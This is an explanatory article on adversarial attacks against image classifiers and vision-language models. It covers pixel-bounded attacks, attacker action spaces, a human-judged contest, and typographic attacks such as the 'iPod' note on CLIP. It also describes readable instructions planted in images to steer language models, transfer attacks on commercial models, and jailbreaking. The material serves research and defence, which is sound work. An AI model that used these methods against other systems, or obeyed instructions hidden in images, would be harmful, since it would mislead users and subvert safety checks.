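# Adversarial robustness beyond small pixel changes: semantic, cross-modal and physical attacks on AI systems that see

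## From small pixel changes to any input an attacker can produce

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep producing correct outputs when somebody chooses its inputs to make it fail. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, use the term for any input an attacker has designed to make a model err, whatever it looks like. This includes an email worded to get past a spam filter, a kind of attack researchers had described by 2004, according to a taxonomy from the US standards agency, NIST (2025).

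In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that a change too small for a person to notice could make a leading image classifier (a model that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories) give the wrong label. For years afterwards, researchers usually used "adversarial example" more narrowly, to mean a picture with a change of that kind. But models now read text in photographs, operate web browsers from screenshots and steer cars and robots, and they can make mistakes because of things anyone can see, such as a label, a pop-up or a printed sign.

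### The pixel-bounded problem

A digital colour picture is a list of numbers, giving the strength of red, green and blue at each point. Each number usually runs from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale it to run from 0 to 1. A classifier f turns the list x into a label. A loss function L measures how badly the classifier's output fits the correct label y: the loss is near zero when the model gives y a high probability and large when it gives y a low one. Training adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the loss small. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to make the loss large:

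maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here δ is the list of amounts the attacker adds to the numbers in x, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest of those amounts, ignoring sign. The constraint therefore lets the attacker change every number in the picture by up to the budget ε.

A common budget is 8/255, which is eight steps on the 255-step scale, or about 3% of the range. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels holds 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Each can stay the same or move by up to eight steps in either direction, which makes 17 options, so the budget allows up to 17 to the power of 150,528 different pictures, a number with about 185,000 digits. Picking one at random would add faint grain and usually not change the model's label.

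An attacker with access to the model's weights can compute the gradient, which gives for each number in the picture how fast the loss rises as that number increases. The fast gradient sign method, one of the attacks described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), changes every number by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. To a first approximation, the loss then rises by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. For the picture above, that is about 4,700 times the average absolute value, because the small effects of 150,528 changes add up. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and bring the picture back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs one particular wrong label.

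The leading defence, adversarial training, runs the attack during training and fits the model to the results. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) write it as a maximisation inside a minimisation. The inner problem is to find, for each training picture, the δ within the budget that causes the greatest loss. The outer problem is to choose the weights that minimise the average of these losses.

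Researchers adopted the bound for two reasons. First, it lets them assume that a person would still give the changed picture the same label. As Gilmer and colleagues explain, researchers can then apply one picture's label to every picture nearby, and a computer can score a model on pictures that nobody has looked at. Second, attacks and defences can be compared because everyone uses the same ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, who first proposed the measure, meant it as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder problems.

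The toy problem is still unsolved. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended classifiers with a standard set of attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's entries with ordinary classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, the most robust entry labels 75.28% of pictures correctly under attack at 8/255. It labels 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and many more categories, the leaderboard halves the budget to 4/255, and the average entry still gets only 46.69% right under attack.

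The bound can be both too loose and too strict as a substitute for human judgement. Bartoldson and colleagues ran a small study in which people labelled CIFAR-10 pictures that had fooled their best model. They estimated that about 10% of attacked pictures no longer fit their original label, although every change was within 8/255. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel counts as a large change under any of the usual measures, though a viewer would hardly notice it. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change about 32 times the 8/255 limit.

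### The 2018 critique

Gilmer and colleagues had a more basic complaint about the assumed attacker. They found that well over fifty recent papers on defences assumed an attacker who receives a picture drawn at random from the data, may change it by up to ε, and wins if the model errs. Many of those papers gave security as their motive, but Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would face these rules and found none. They concluded that the defence papers had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" unconnected to any specific security concern.

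They proposed describing an attacker by an action space, the set of inputs the attacker is free to submit, instead of by ε. They distinguished five such spaces.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that no person can detect | A stop sign with invisible alterations, common in research papers; Gilmer and colleagues knew of no real case that needs the invisibility |
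| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | A pirate crops or re-films a pay-per-view boxing match to get it past a copyright detector |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real input | A television advertisement carries a hidden command to a voice assistant while the owner is in the room |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that delivers a required payload | A spammer writes any email that passes the filter and still advertises the product |
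| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

A pixel budget seems a poor fit for these examples. The pirate's viewers know that the stream is a copy and will tolerate a strange border around it, so the pirate has no reason to keep the change small. The spammer has no original to stay close to, so there is no distance for ε to limit. The voice-assistant attacker comes closest to needing stealth, but stealth matters only if someone is there to become suspicious and the assistant doesn't answer aloud.

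All five action spaces assume the attacker gains by making the model mislabel something. Sometimes the attacker has an easier option, and the paper's best-known illustration of this is a photograph of a knocked-over stop sign. Suppose someone wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction. Designing a subtle pattern for the sign takes expertise, and the pattern may fail on the car's actual model or in different light. Pushing the sign over, or putting a bag over it, takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. Signs also blow down in the wind, so the makers of self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that such an attack lies outside the adversarial-example game, and that a perfect sign classifier would not stop it.

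They raised a second difficulty, which they called the test set attack, in which the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training tends to raise the error rate on such pictures, which makes this attack easier. In Bunzel's figures, the most robust CIFAR-10 model errs on 6.4% of unaltered pictures and the best ordinary model on 0.5%. Some of that gap comes from architecture rather than from the defence. The leaderboard's entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 are on average 12.0 points less accurate than the best ordinary model, but 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

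In the 2018 paper, Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this point. He argued that the number of errors matters little for security, because attackers want errors that are easy to find, recur reliably and are shared by many models, and small pixel changes produce such errors. He thought designers should weigh errors on ordinary inputs against errors under attack according to how often they expect attacks. One defended model in the paper was a better choice than the undefended model only if attacks made up more than 7.1% of inputs.

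Gilmer and colleagues also tested a classifier of handwritten digits that nobody had managed to fool by changing each pixel by at most 30% of the brightness range. When they changed only the background, leaving the digit legible, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also worked well, and half of the successful attempts needed no more than six tries. This surprised no one, including the researchers, because the defence was not designed for such attacks. Still, it is evidence against the hope that solving the toy problem of small pixel changes would solve others.

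Carlini, Athalye, Goodfellow and colleagues (2019) replied the next year in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences. They concede that the pixel-bounded game is "highly limited" and that success in it does not imply success against realistic attackers. But they hold that a model which fails in the limited game will almost certainly fail in a realistic one too, since an attacker who may submit any picture may also submit one with small changes.

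That holds for an attacker who uploads a file and so sets every pixel directly. It holds less well for what Kurakin and colleagues call a physical attack, in which someone places an object in front of a camera. This attacker cannot set the 150,528 pixel values directly, because they also depend on the lens, the distance and the light. A vehicle that fails the pixel test might therefore withstand some roadside attackers, a possibility that the "almost certainly" in the defenders' reply allows for.

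Evidence from outside the laboratory supports Gilmer and colleagues' account of what attackers do. NIST describes a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake web pages used to steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used optimisation. The sample could not include attacks that had fooled the detector outright, so the study may have missed more sophisticated ones. NIST also reports more than 80,000 attempts in the second half of 2020 to fool the identity checks of ID.me, a face-recognition service, with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people.

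The two positions are compatible. Small pixel changes remain a fair minimum test for any model whose input an attacker can edit directly. The other four action spaces need their own tests, which the organisers of a 2018 contest with no limit on pixel changes set out to provide.

### How a vision-language model takes in a picture

The models in the 2018 debate mostly produced only a label. A vision-language model accepts both pictures and text and replies in text, so an attacker can try to make it give a false description, give a forbidden answer or take an action. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) divides such a model into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins the two in a shared internal representation.

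Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, built one whose parts are easy to tell apart. An image encoder with about 400 million parameters divides the picture into patches and turns each patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. A projector with 50 million parameters converts each of these into the kind of embedding that the language model uses for tokens, the words and pieces of words in a text. The language model, GLM-5.2, has 743 billion parameters. It receives the converted patches and the user's question in a single sequence:

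answer = f([P(E(x)); emb(q)])

In this formula, x is the picture, E the encoder, P the projector, q the question, emb(q) the embeddings of its words, and f the language model. The square brackets join the two lists end to end. The language model handles the patches "exactly as if they were token embeddings". Lee and colleagues trained only the projector. Most current models train the encoder and the language model together, but they turn pictures into text in broadly the same way.

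Each part can be attacked, and the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) covers them in turn. The encoder is usually trained on large collections of images before it is connected to a language model, and it keeps its existing weaknesses. Small pixel changes of the kind that fool a classifier can fool the encoder too. The language model may have little chance to repair the damage. Lee and colleagues found that a simple statistical test on the projector's output could already tell the patches of an object from the background, with a score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The 78 layers of the language model added at most 0.03 to that score. If other models work the same way, an attacker who corrupts the encoder's output corrupts most of what the language model will learn about the picture.

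Attackers can also exploit the shared representation, in which pictures, sounds and sentences with related meanings are supposed to receive similar embeddings. An attacker can choose a target embedding, such as that of a particular sentence, and search for a picture or sound whose embedding is close to it. A person may notice no resemblance between the result and the target. Jain and colleagues add that an attacker can disrupt the step that joins the inputs, so that the model gives too much weight to one kind of input and too little to another.

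An attacker can target the language model by putting instructions in a picture in plain, legible letters, because the model can read and follows instructions. Words in a picture reach it in the same sequence as the user's words. Nothing in the formula above ranks the user's text above the picture, so any such ranking must come from training. Lee and colleagues also measured how far the two kinds of input blend in GLM-5.2. The similarity between the average image token and the average text token rose from 0.02 on entering the model to 0.91 by its last layers, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in direction.

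Jain and colleagues still define the problem formally in the old way, with a separate budget εᵢ for each kind of input. This suits attacks on the encoder and many attacks on the shared representation, but ε means little when the attack is a readable sentence on a sign.

### What the attacker knows, and how to count success

A threat model sets out what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues require one for every defence, because without it no experiment could prove the defence wrong. The five action spaces describe what the attacker can do, and researchers use a short set of terms for what the attacker knows.

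In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither and can at most send inputs and see the answers. NIST uses "gray-box" for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's design but not its weights. Black-box attacks are closer to what most outsiders can manage, while defenders can use white-box attacks to learn how badly a model could fail. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues catalogued in detail, 36 assume a black-box attacker, 16 a white-box one and 4 a gray-box one, and 9 mix these assumptions.

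An attacker can build an adversarial example on a model whose weights are available, then use it against one whose weights are secret. This is called transfer. Kurakin and colleagues report that anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of examples still work on the second model, depending on the models and the data. Building one example against several models at once makes it more likely to transfer.

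Small pixel changes still transfer to commercial systems, so attacks through visible content have added to the older problem without replacing it. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all accessed through their ordinary browser pages, described an altered photograph of a panda as a dog. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) covers attacks on GPT-5, Claude and Gemini with budgets of 8 and 16 steps. At 16 steps, volunteers judged only about a third of the altered pictures to be altered. In one case, OpenAI's o3, which can zoom in on parts of a picture as it reasons, flagged the centre of an altered image as uncertain and inspected it, but still gave an answer close to the one the attacker wanted.

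An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it must defeat. Carlini and colleagues consider any other kind of test nearly worthless, and past results support them. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 proposed defences that three follow-up papers had shown to be weaker than reported. A common flaw was gradient masking, in which a defence spoils the gradients that guide attackers but does not fix the model's mistakes. Attackers could then find inputs that fooled a substitute model and use them against the defended one. Designers have to assume that a defence's workings will leak, a rule known as Kerckhoffs's principle that cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century.

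Researchers usually score attacks by attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker reaches the goal. This rate depends heavily on the model and the budget. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) measured targeted attacks on several small models. The success rate generally rose with the budget ε, but for Phi-3.5-Vision it stayed at around 2% at every budget.

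An attack's success rate depends just as much on what counts as success. If one attack causes any wrong description 90% of the time and another causes one particular false sentence 30% of the time, those rates do not show which attack is stronger or which model is safer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of success rates have this defect. Their examples come from jailbreaking, which means talking a model out of its safety rules.

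With pixel attacks, researchers can fix ε, the limit on how much an attack may change the image, and compare results under the same limit. Carlini and colleagues advise plotting the success rate against ε. For attacks with no limit, they advise reporting the size of the change instead, because such attacks should always succeed eventually. This advice is of little use for a printed sign or a pop-up, where the number of altered pixels has little to do with how hard the attack was to mount. Some researchers argue that the field no longer makes measurable progress.

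## The bird-or-bicycle contest and testing with human judges

If attackers may submit any picture, rather than a slightly altered copy of a labelled one, people have to decide what each picture shows. Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, announced a public contest that would use human judges for this. The organisers came from OpenAI and Google Brain, an AI research group at Google. Attackers could photograph a bird, render one in 3D, assemble one in an image editor or generate one with a model. A classifier would lose if it confidently labelled a picture a bicycle when all the human judges agreed that it showed a bird.

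In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) aimed for a classifier that never makes a confident mistake. A home assistant can ask its owner whom to text when it is unsure, but a confident mistake sends the message to a stranger. A model's own confidence gave little protection, because classifiers often assigned high confidence to blatant errors.

### The rules

The organisers chose birds and bicycles because people tell them apart easily and ordinary classifiers score perfectly on ordinary test pictures, while a program written without machine learning would probably fail.

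The contest rules required at least three people to label each submitted picture. Each labeller would say separately whether it contained a bird and whether it contained a bicycle, counting any depiction of either. They could answer "definitely yes", "definitely no" or one of two grades of "not sure", and could choose "definitely" only if they were also confident that no other labeller would give the opposite answer. A picture counted only if everyone answered "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other. The object also had to fill at least half the picture, with no part hidden or cut off, and be either real or a photorealistic rendering. These rules excluded a bird riding a bicycle, an aerial view of a park and random noise.

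A defence could answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and could abstain on every attack without penalty. To stop defences from abstaining on everything, the organisers kept a private set of ordinary pictures. A defence had to label 80% of them correctly and could abstain on the remaining 20%. A classifier that recognised typical photographs and abstained on anything odd could therefore have won within the rules. In use, however, an attacker could make such a classifier abstain at will, which would be a bigger problem in a moving car than in a home assistant.

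The contest was white-box, so attackers could search for mistakes on their own computers for as long as they liked. Each team could submit up to ten pictures a day, which kept the labellers' workload down but did little to protect the defences. Every few weeks a review board would "stake" the most promising defences by offering a small prize for breaking them. Half the prize pool would go to the first staked defence to survive 90 days, and the other half would pay for successful attacks. The organisers had not fixed the size of the pool. They would publish each week's attacks, and a new defence had to withstand all earlier attacks. Defenders could appeal if they thought a winning picture was ambiguous.

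A defence lost if it made a single mistake, so the contest could prove that a defence was unsafe. Surviving for 90 days would have shown only that nobody had found a mistake while a prize was on offer.

### The warm-up, and what became of the contest

Before opening the contest, the organisers wanted proof that a classifier could withstand three fixed attacks. SPSA changes every pixel slightly and estimates the gradient from how the model's outputs change. The boundary attack uses only the model's final label and moves a picture along the border between the two classes. The spatial attack tries a grid of small shifts and rotations until one fools the model.

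The project's page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists each model's score on the 80% of pictures on which it was most confident. An ordinary classifier labelled every unaltered picture correctly and 92.2% of the shifted and rotated ones, but only 1.6% under SPSA and 4% under the boundary attack. In a simpler version of the task, with two kinds of handwritten digit, a classifier trained to resist pixel changes got none of the shifted and rotated digits right. In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a bird-or-bicycle model that scored 100% against all three attacks.

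Brown and colleagues had warned that a perfect score might not show that a model was robust. They wrote a sham defence, a few lines of code that added random noise to each picture and reported only 0 or 1 instead of probabilities. Both attacks failed against it, because the noise keeps moving the border that the boundary attack has to follow, and the rounding masks the gradient that SPSA has to estimate. Qin and Uesato's model may have been far better than this sham, but only the open contest could have tested whether it was.

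The open contest seems never to have started. A copy of the project's page at Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, has an April 2020 note that the organisers were checking Qin and Uesato's entry and preparing the launch. The last change to the code came on 17 September 2020, and Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, a listing updated in December 2025, still gives that date. The project's page records no staked defence, attacker's picture or prize, and doesn't explain why updates stopped.

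### A definition built on human labels

Researchers kept producing unrestricted attacks, mostly by recolouring photographs or remaking them with image generators. They often described the results as natural or imperceptible. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, found that no earlier paper had tested such claims on people in a statistically sound way. They also gave the term a precise definition, which it had lacked.

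Take a picture x that has exactly one correct label, which the model f gives. The attacker turns x into x′ by some change that no pixel budget describes. Let P_H(y | x) be the share of people who would give x the label y, so that argmax P_H(y | x) is the commonest human label. Let R_H(x) be people's rating of how modified x looks, and E its average. Then x′ is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

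1. argmax P_H(y | x′) = argmax P_H(y | x)
2. f(x′) ≠ argmax P_H(y | x′)
3. |E[R_H(x′)] − E[R_H(x)]| ≤ Δ

The first condition requires the most common human label to stay the same, and the second requires the model to give a different one. The third requires people to find the altered pictures about as genuine as the originals, within a tolerance Δ.

Without the assumptions about x, an attacker could claim success by leaving alone a picture the model already mislabels, or by pushing the model from one valid label to another. For example, a photograph of a desk might be correctly labeled either "keyboard" or "mouse", so a model that switches between them has made no mistake.

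The second loophole stays partly open, because the definition requires only the original picture to have a single correct label. Suppose ten people all call the original a bird. After the alteration, four say "bird", three say "kite" and three say "aeroplane". "Bird" is still the most common answer, so the first condition holds. If the model answers "kite", the definition counts that as an error, even though three of the ten people gave the same answer. The 2018 contest required unanimity, so it would have excluded the altered picture.

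The two standards also differ on visible editing. An obvious photomontage of a bird could win the contest if nobody doubted it showed a real bird, but it would fail Fazlija and colleagues' third condition. Their definition suits an attacker who must avoid suspicion, and it leaves out pictures made from scratch because they have no original to compare with.

### Six attacks and 346 judges

Fazlija and colleagues then tested six published attacks on people recruited online. Volunteers first took a colour-blindness test and had to pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. Each then rated 106 pictures from −2, "definitely modified", to +2, "definitely real". Fifty were unaltered photographs from ImageNet, 50 had been altered by one of the attacks and six were attention checks. After exclusions, 346 people had supplied 17,300 ratings of altered pictures and 17,300 of unaltered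 ones.

The attacks targeted a classifier trained to resist pixel changes of up to 4/255. Three of the attacks change colours. SemAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture, while cAdv and NCF recolour regions of it. The other three, DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA, use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators.

| Attack | Share of pictures that fooled the classifier | Average rating, altered pictures | Average rating, unaltered pictures |
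|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| NCF | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| AdvPP | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| ACA | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 |

Fazlija and colleagues report average ratings, not the share of altered pictures that people spotted, but the averages show fairly clearly that people noticed the alterations. Because failing to find a difference would not prove that people see none, the researchers used an equivalence test. An attack passes only if the data show that the average ratings of altered and unaltered pictures are within 0.2 points of each other. All six attacks failed. Even AdvPP, the least conspicuous, had a gap of 1.1 points. NCF fooled the classifier most often and was also the most obvious to people.

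The study probably made the attacks easier to spot than they would be in ordinary use. The volunteers knew that some pictures were edited and were looking for the signs, which few people do when scrolling past a photograph. The classifier was also unusually robust, so the attacks may have had to make larger changes than they would against a weaker one. The volunteers judged only how genuine each picture looked, so the study tested the third condition of the definition but not the first. That matters for ACA because the researchers say its pictures only vaguely resemble the originals.

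The table also shows that people's ratings depend on what else they have seen. They trusted real photographs less when the fakes were better. The unaltered photographs came from the same collection in every experiment, yet their average rating was about 1.0 alongside DiffAttack's pictures and 0.59 alongside AdvPP's.

A study with human judges costs about £215. Software would cost less, but the substitutes that Fazlija and colleagues tried were unreliable. NCF ranked best of the six attacks on a combined set of standard image-quality measures. OpenAI's GPT-4o recognised 95% of NCF's pictures as altered but only 29% of AdvPP's, which people also found hardest to spot.

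### When people disagree or are fooled themselves

Using people as judges assumes that the attack does not fool them too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested this by showing 38 people pictures for about a fifteenth of a second each, followed by flashes of random pattern. The viewers then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". Nobody can compute gradients for a human brain, so the researchers relied on attacks transferring from classifiers to people. They built each picture to fool ten classifiers at once, after adding a layer to each classifier that imitated the blurring of human vision away from the centre of gaze. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 steps out of 255, which people could notice but which usually did not alter what they saw when they had time to look.

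People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals. Since the changes might simply have spoiled the pictures, the researchers also tested the same pattern of changes added upside down, which caused fewer mistakes. In another test, neither of the answers offered was right. For example, a viewer might have to choose between "cat" and "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane altered to make a classifier see a dog. Viewers picked the attacker's label more often than chance for all three pairs of classes.

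A sceptic could object that a picture that people take for a dog has become a picture of a dog, so nobody has been fooled. Elsayed and colleagues answered that people with unlimited time generally still gave the original label. This answer uses unhurried labels to check hurried ones, which leaves nothing to check the unhurried labels against. The researchers conceded that any attempt to fool people with no time limit would need a better source of truth than human labels.

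Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. With the large 32-step changes, 50 people mistook cats and dogs for each other 13.5% of the time, compared with 8.9% when the pattern of changes was upside down. Some of the earlier effect may therefore have come from changes that covered up useful parts of the picture.

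The researchers then set limits of 2 to 16 steps on the changes. They showed people two versions of the same photograph, altered towards different classes, and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. The photograph might show an omelette, so there was no correct answer. The 389 participants more often chose the version that classifiers also scored as more cat-like. At two steps, people chose it 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network that the researchers had not used to build the pictures selected it 85.3% of the time.

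This influence is real but poses little threat to a contest with human judges. It can slightly sway people's choice between two versions of an omelette picture, but it does not make them call the omelette a cat. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single pictures, participants made few errors even at 16 steps.

The way researchers ask the question can also create agreement between people and machines. *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, by Zhou and Firestone (2019), reports that people could reliably predict the labels that machines gave to adversarial images, including some that looked like television static. Dujmović and colleagues replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the agreement was weak and varied widely. They thought people were making educated guesses from features such as colour, helped by a short list of possible answers.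 When they controlled for such factors, agreement fell almost to chance. The 2018 contest avoided much of this problem by letting labellers answer "not sure" and discarding any picture that received that answer.

### What a human label can settle

If several people with time to look all see a bicycle and a classifier confidently reports a bird, the classifier is wrong, however the picture was made. This test needs no pixel budget, but it covers only clear pictures, and systems in use also have to handle unclear ones. Under the contest's rules, a bicycle half hidden behind a parked car could never count against a defence, though a driver would want a car to notice it. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes CATS4ML, a later public challenge to find pictures that classifiers get wrong. Its designers, by contrast, argued that test sets contain too few pictures with the natural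 ambiguity of the real world, and that this hides how models will fail.

Unclear pictures may also matter more as classifiers improve. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) reports that when researchers pushed pictures of bicycles towards the point where a more robust bird-or-bicycle classifier would change its answer, the pictures took on visible features of birds. If that holds generally, a very robust classifier's remaining mistakes will tend to be on pictures that human judges would also find unclear. The contest would discard those pictures, while a majority vote would settle them by a narrow margin.

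Some questions have answers that do not depend on what people see. Elsayed and colleagues give the example of a model that decides whether a number is prime, which hurried people would judge poorly. People can also be wrong about photographs, since a good enough rendering of a bird passes every human check even though there was no bird. Human labels are evidence of what a picture appears to show, but knowing what was really there requires knowing how the picture was made. Researchers who test physical attacks usually know this because they put the object in front of the camera themselves.

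## The apple labelled "iPod": written words that override the picture

In March 2021, researchers at OpenAI published a photograph of a Granny Smith apple with a handwritten "iPod" note stuck to it. They had shown it to CLIP, a model that compares pictures with written captions, which OpenAI had announced two months earlier. CLIP had labelled the bare apple correctly. With the note attached, it classified the apple as an iPod with near certainty, according to the Alignment Newsletter.

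The judges of the 2018 contest would easily have agreed that this picture contains an apple and no iPod. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) calls this a typographic attack, in which words written in a scene lead the model to report the object they name instead of what is there. Attackers need no access to the model's weights, and OpenAI remarked that the method takes "no more technology than pen and paper". Words in a picture can also work as commands, as with the printed signs for cars and drones in a later section, but the note on the apple only names an absent object.

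### How CLIP chooses a label

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and sentences into embeddings of the same length. OpenAI trained the two together on pictures and captions from the internet, so that each picture's embedding would lie close to that of its own caption. The model has no fixed list of categories. Anyone who wants to use it as a classifier writes one caption for each possible label, and CLIP then works in five steps:

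1. The image encoder turns the picture into an embedding u.
2. The text encoder turns each caption i into an embedding vᵢ.
3. The model computes the cosine similarity of the picture and each caption, cᵢ = (u · vᵢ) / (‖u‖ ‖vᵢ‖). This is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
4. It multiplies each similarity by a scale s, which is about 100 in the models OpenAI released, and turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1: pᵢ = exp(s cᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(s cⱼ).
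5. The caption with the highest probability supplies the label.

The fourth step makes the output very sensitive to small changes. The similarities in this example are invented, and the probabilities follow from them with s = 100.

| Caption | Similarity, no note | Probability | Similarity, with note | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of an apple" | 0.27 | 95.2% | 0.27 | 4.7% |
| "a photo of an iPod" | 0.24 | 4.7% | 0.30 | 95.3% |
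| "a photo of a library" | 0.18 | under 0.1% | 0.18 | under 0.1% |

Only one similarity has changed, by 0.06, and the picture is as close to the apple caption as it was before. The ratio of two probabilities is exp(s × the difference between their similarities), so each extra 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and 0.06 multiplies them by about 400. "Near certainty" therefore means that one caption had a higher similarity than the others on the list, perhaps by a small margin. A caption such as "an apple with a note saying iPod" might have scored higher than both, but the model can only choose from the captions it is given.

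### Neurons that respond to a thing and to its name

Goh and colleagues looked inside the image encoder and found a likely reason why the note brings the picture closer to the iPod caption. A neuron in such a network is a number that the network computes from its input, and researchers can look for the pictures that make it large. One neuron in CLIP responded to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, to comic-book drawings of him and to a picture of the word "spider". Goh and colleagues compared it with a human neuron described in 2005, which responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to sketches of her and to her written name. In Inception v1, an older image classifier, a neuron that detects people responded to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings or text.

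CLIP's training favours such neurons. Captions for pictures of shop signs or products often repeat the words shown, so an encoder that can read will match more pictures to their captions. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read, and he proposed the attacks after the team found that it was using text to classify pictures.

One neuron in CLIP, which OpenAI calls the finance neuron, responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". The researchers predicted from this that dollar signs could make CLIP classify other images as piggy banks, and it did so when they laid the signs over a photograph of a dog. This is the most informative example because "$$$" is not one of the labels CLIP could choose from, so CLIP could not simply have matched a written word to the same word in a caption, as it may have done with the apple.

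To measure how often such attacks succeed, Goh and colleagues placed a chosen text eight times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, always in the same places and font. They counted a success only when the text changed the model's first choice to the target.

| Text added | Target label | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
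| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The best attacks reached a success rate of 97%. The researchers had searched for texts that worked well, partly by trying every short class name in ImageNet, so these rates apply to an attacker who can freely choose the target. A word picked at random would presumably do worse.

The researchers measured the rates with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on CLIP's image features, rather than by comparing images with captions. The probe had learned from ordinary photographs labelled with the object shown. Printed words still misled it, so awkwardly worded captions cannot be the whole explanation.

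### Written labels against pixel changes

Within days, Stanislav Fort asked in *Pixels still beat text* (2021) whether a written label is stronger than a small change to the pixels. Fort handwrote the ten CIFAR-10 category names and pasted them onto the test pictures. With the correct name on each of the 10,000 pictures, CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. A wrong name usually led CLIP to label the picture with that name.

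Fort then followed the gradient to find small pixel changes that would make CLIP assign the stickered pictures to a third category, which typically took fewer than 100 steps. In one example, a sticker reading "deer" had made CLIP label a bird as a deer, and a barely visible pixel change then made it label the picture as an automobile with 98% confidence. Stickers with the correct label had made the task trivially easy for CLIP, but they did not make the pixel attack any harder. Adding a fresh sticker changed the label back, and another pixel attack reversed it again, so the label always depended on the most recent change.

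The results were less clear when Fort altered only part of the picture. In the deer example, CLIP still labelled the picture an automobile, with 96% confidence, when everything except the sticker was altered. Altering only the sticker often failed, perhaps because it covers a small area, and CLIP could still partly read the word. When Fort moved an altered sticker onto new pictures, CLIP named the real object despite both the word and the pixel change.

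Fort's evidence is mostly single examples, and the title suggests a more general comparison than the one Fort made. The pixel attack needs the model's weights and an image file in which the attacker can set every value. An attacker who sticks a handwritten note on an apple needs neither, because the note can reach the model through someone else's camera. Fort did not consider the stickers a traditional adversarial attack.

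### Is reading the label a mistake?

In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah objected to the suggestion that CLIP had made an elementary error. The picture shows an apple and a piece of paper labelled "iPod", and CLIP had to complete a caption with a single name from ImageNet's list. Shah thought it quite possible that the model represented both the apple and the label, and that the forced choice hid one of them. On that view, the evidence did not justify saying that CLIP "thinks it is looking at an iPod".

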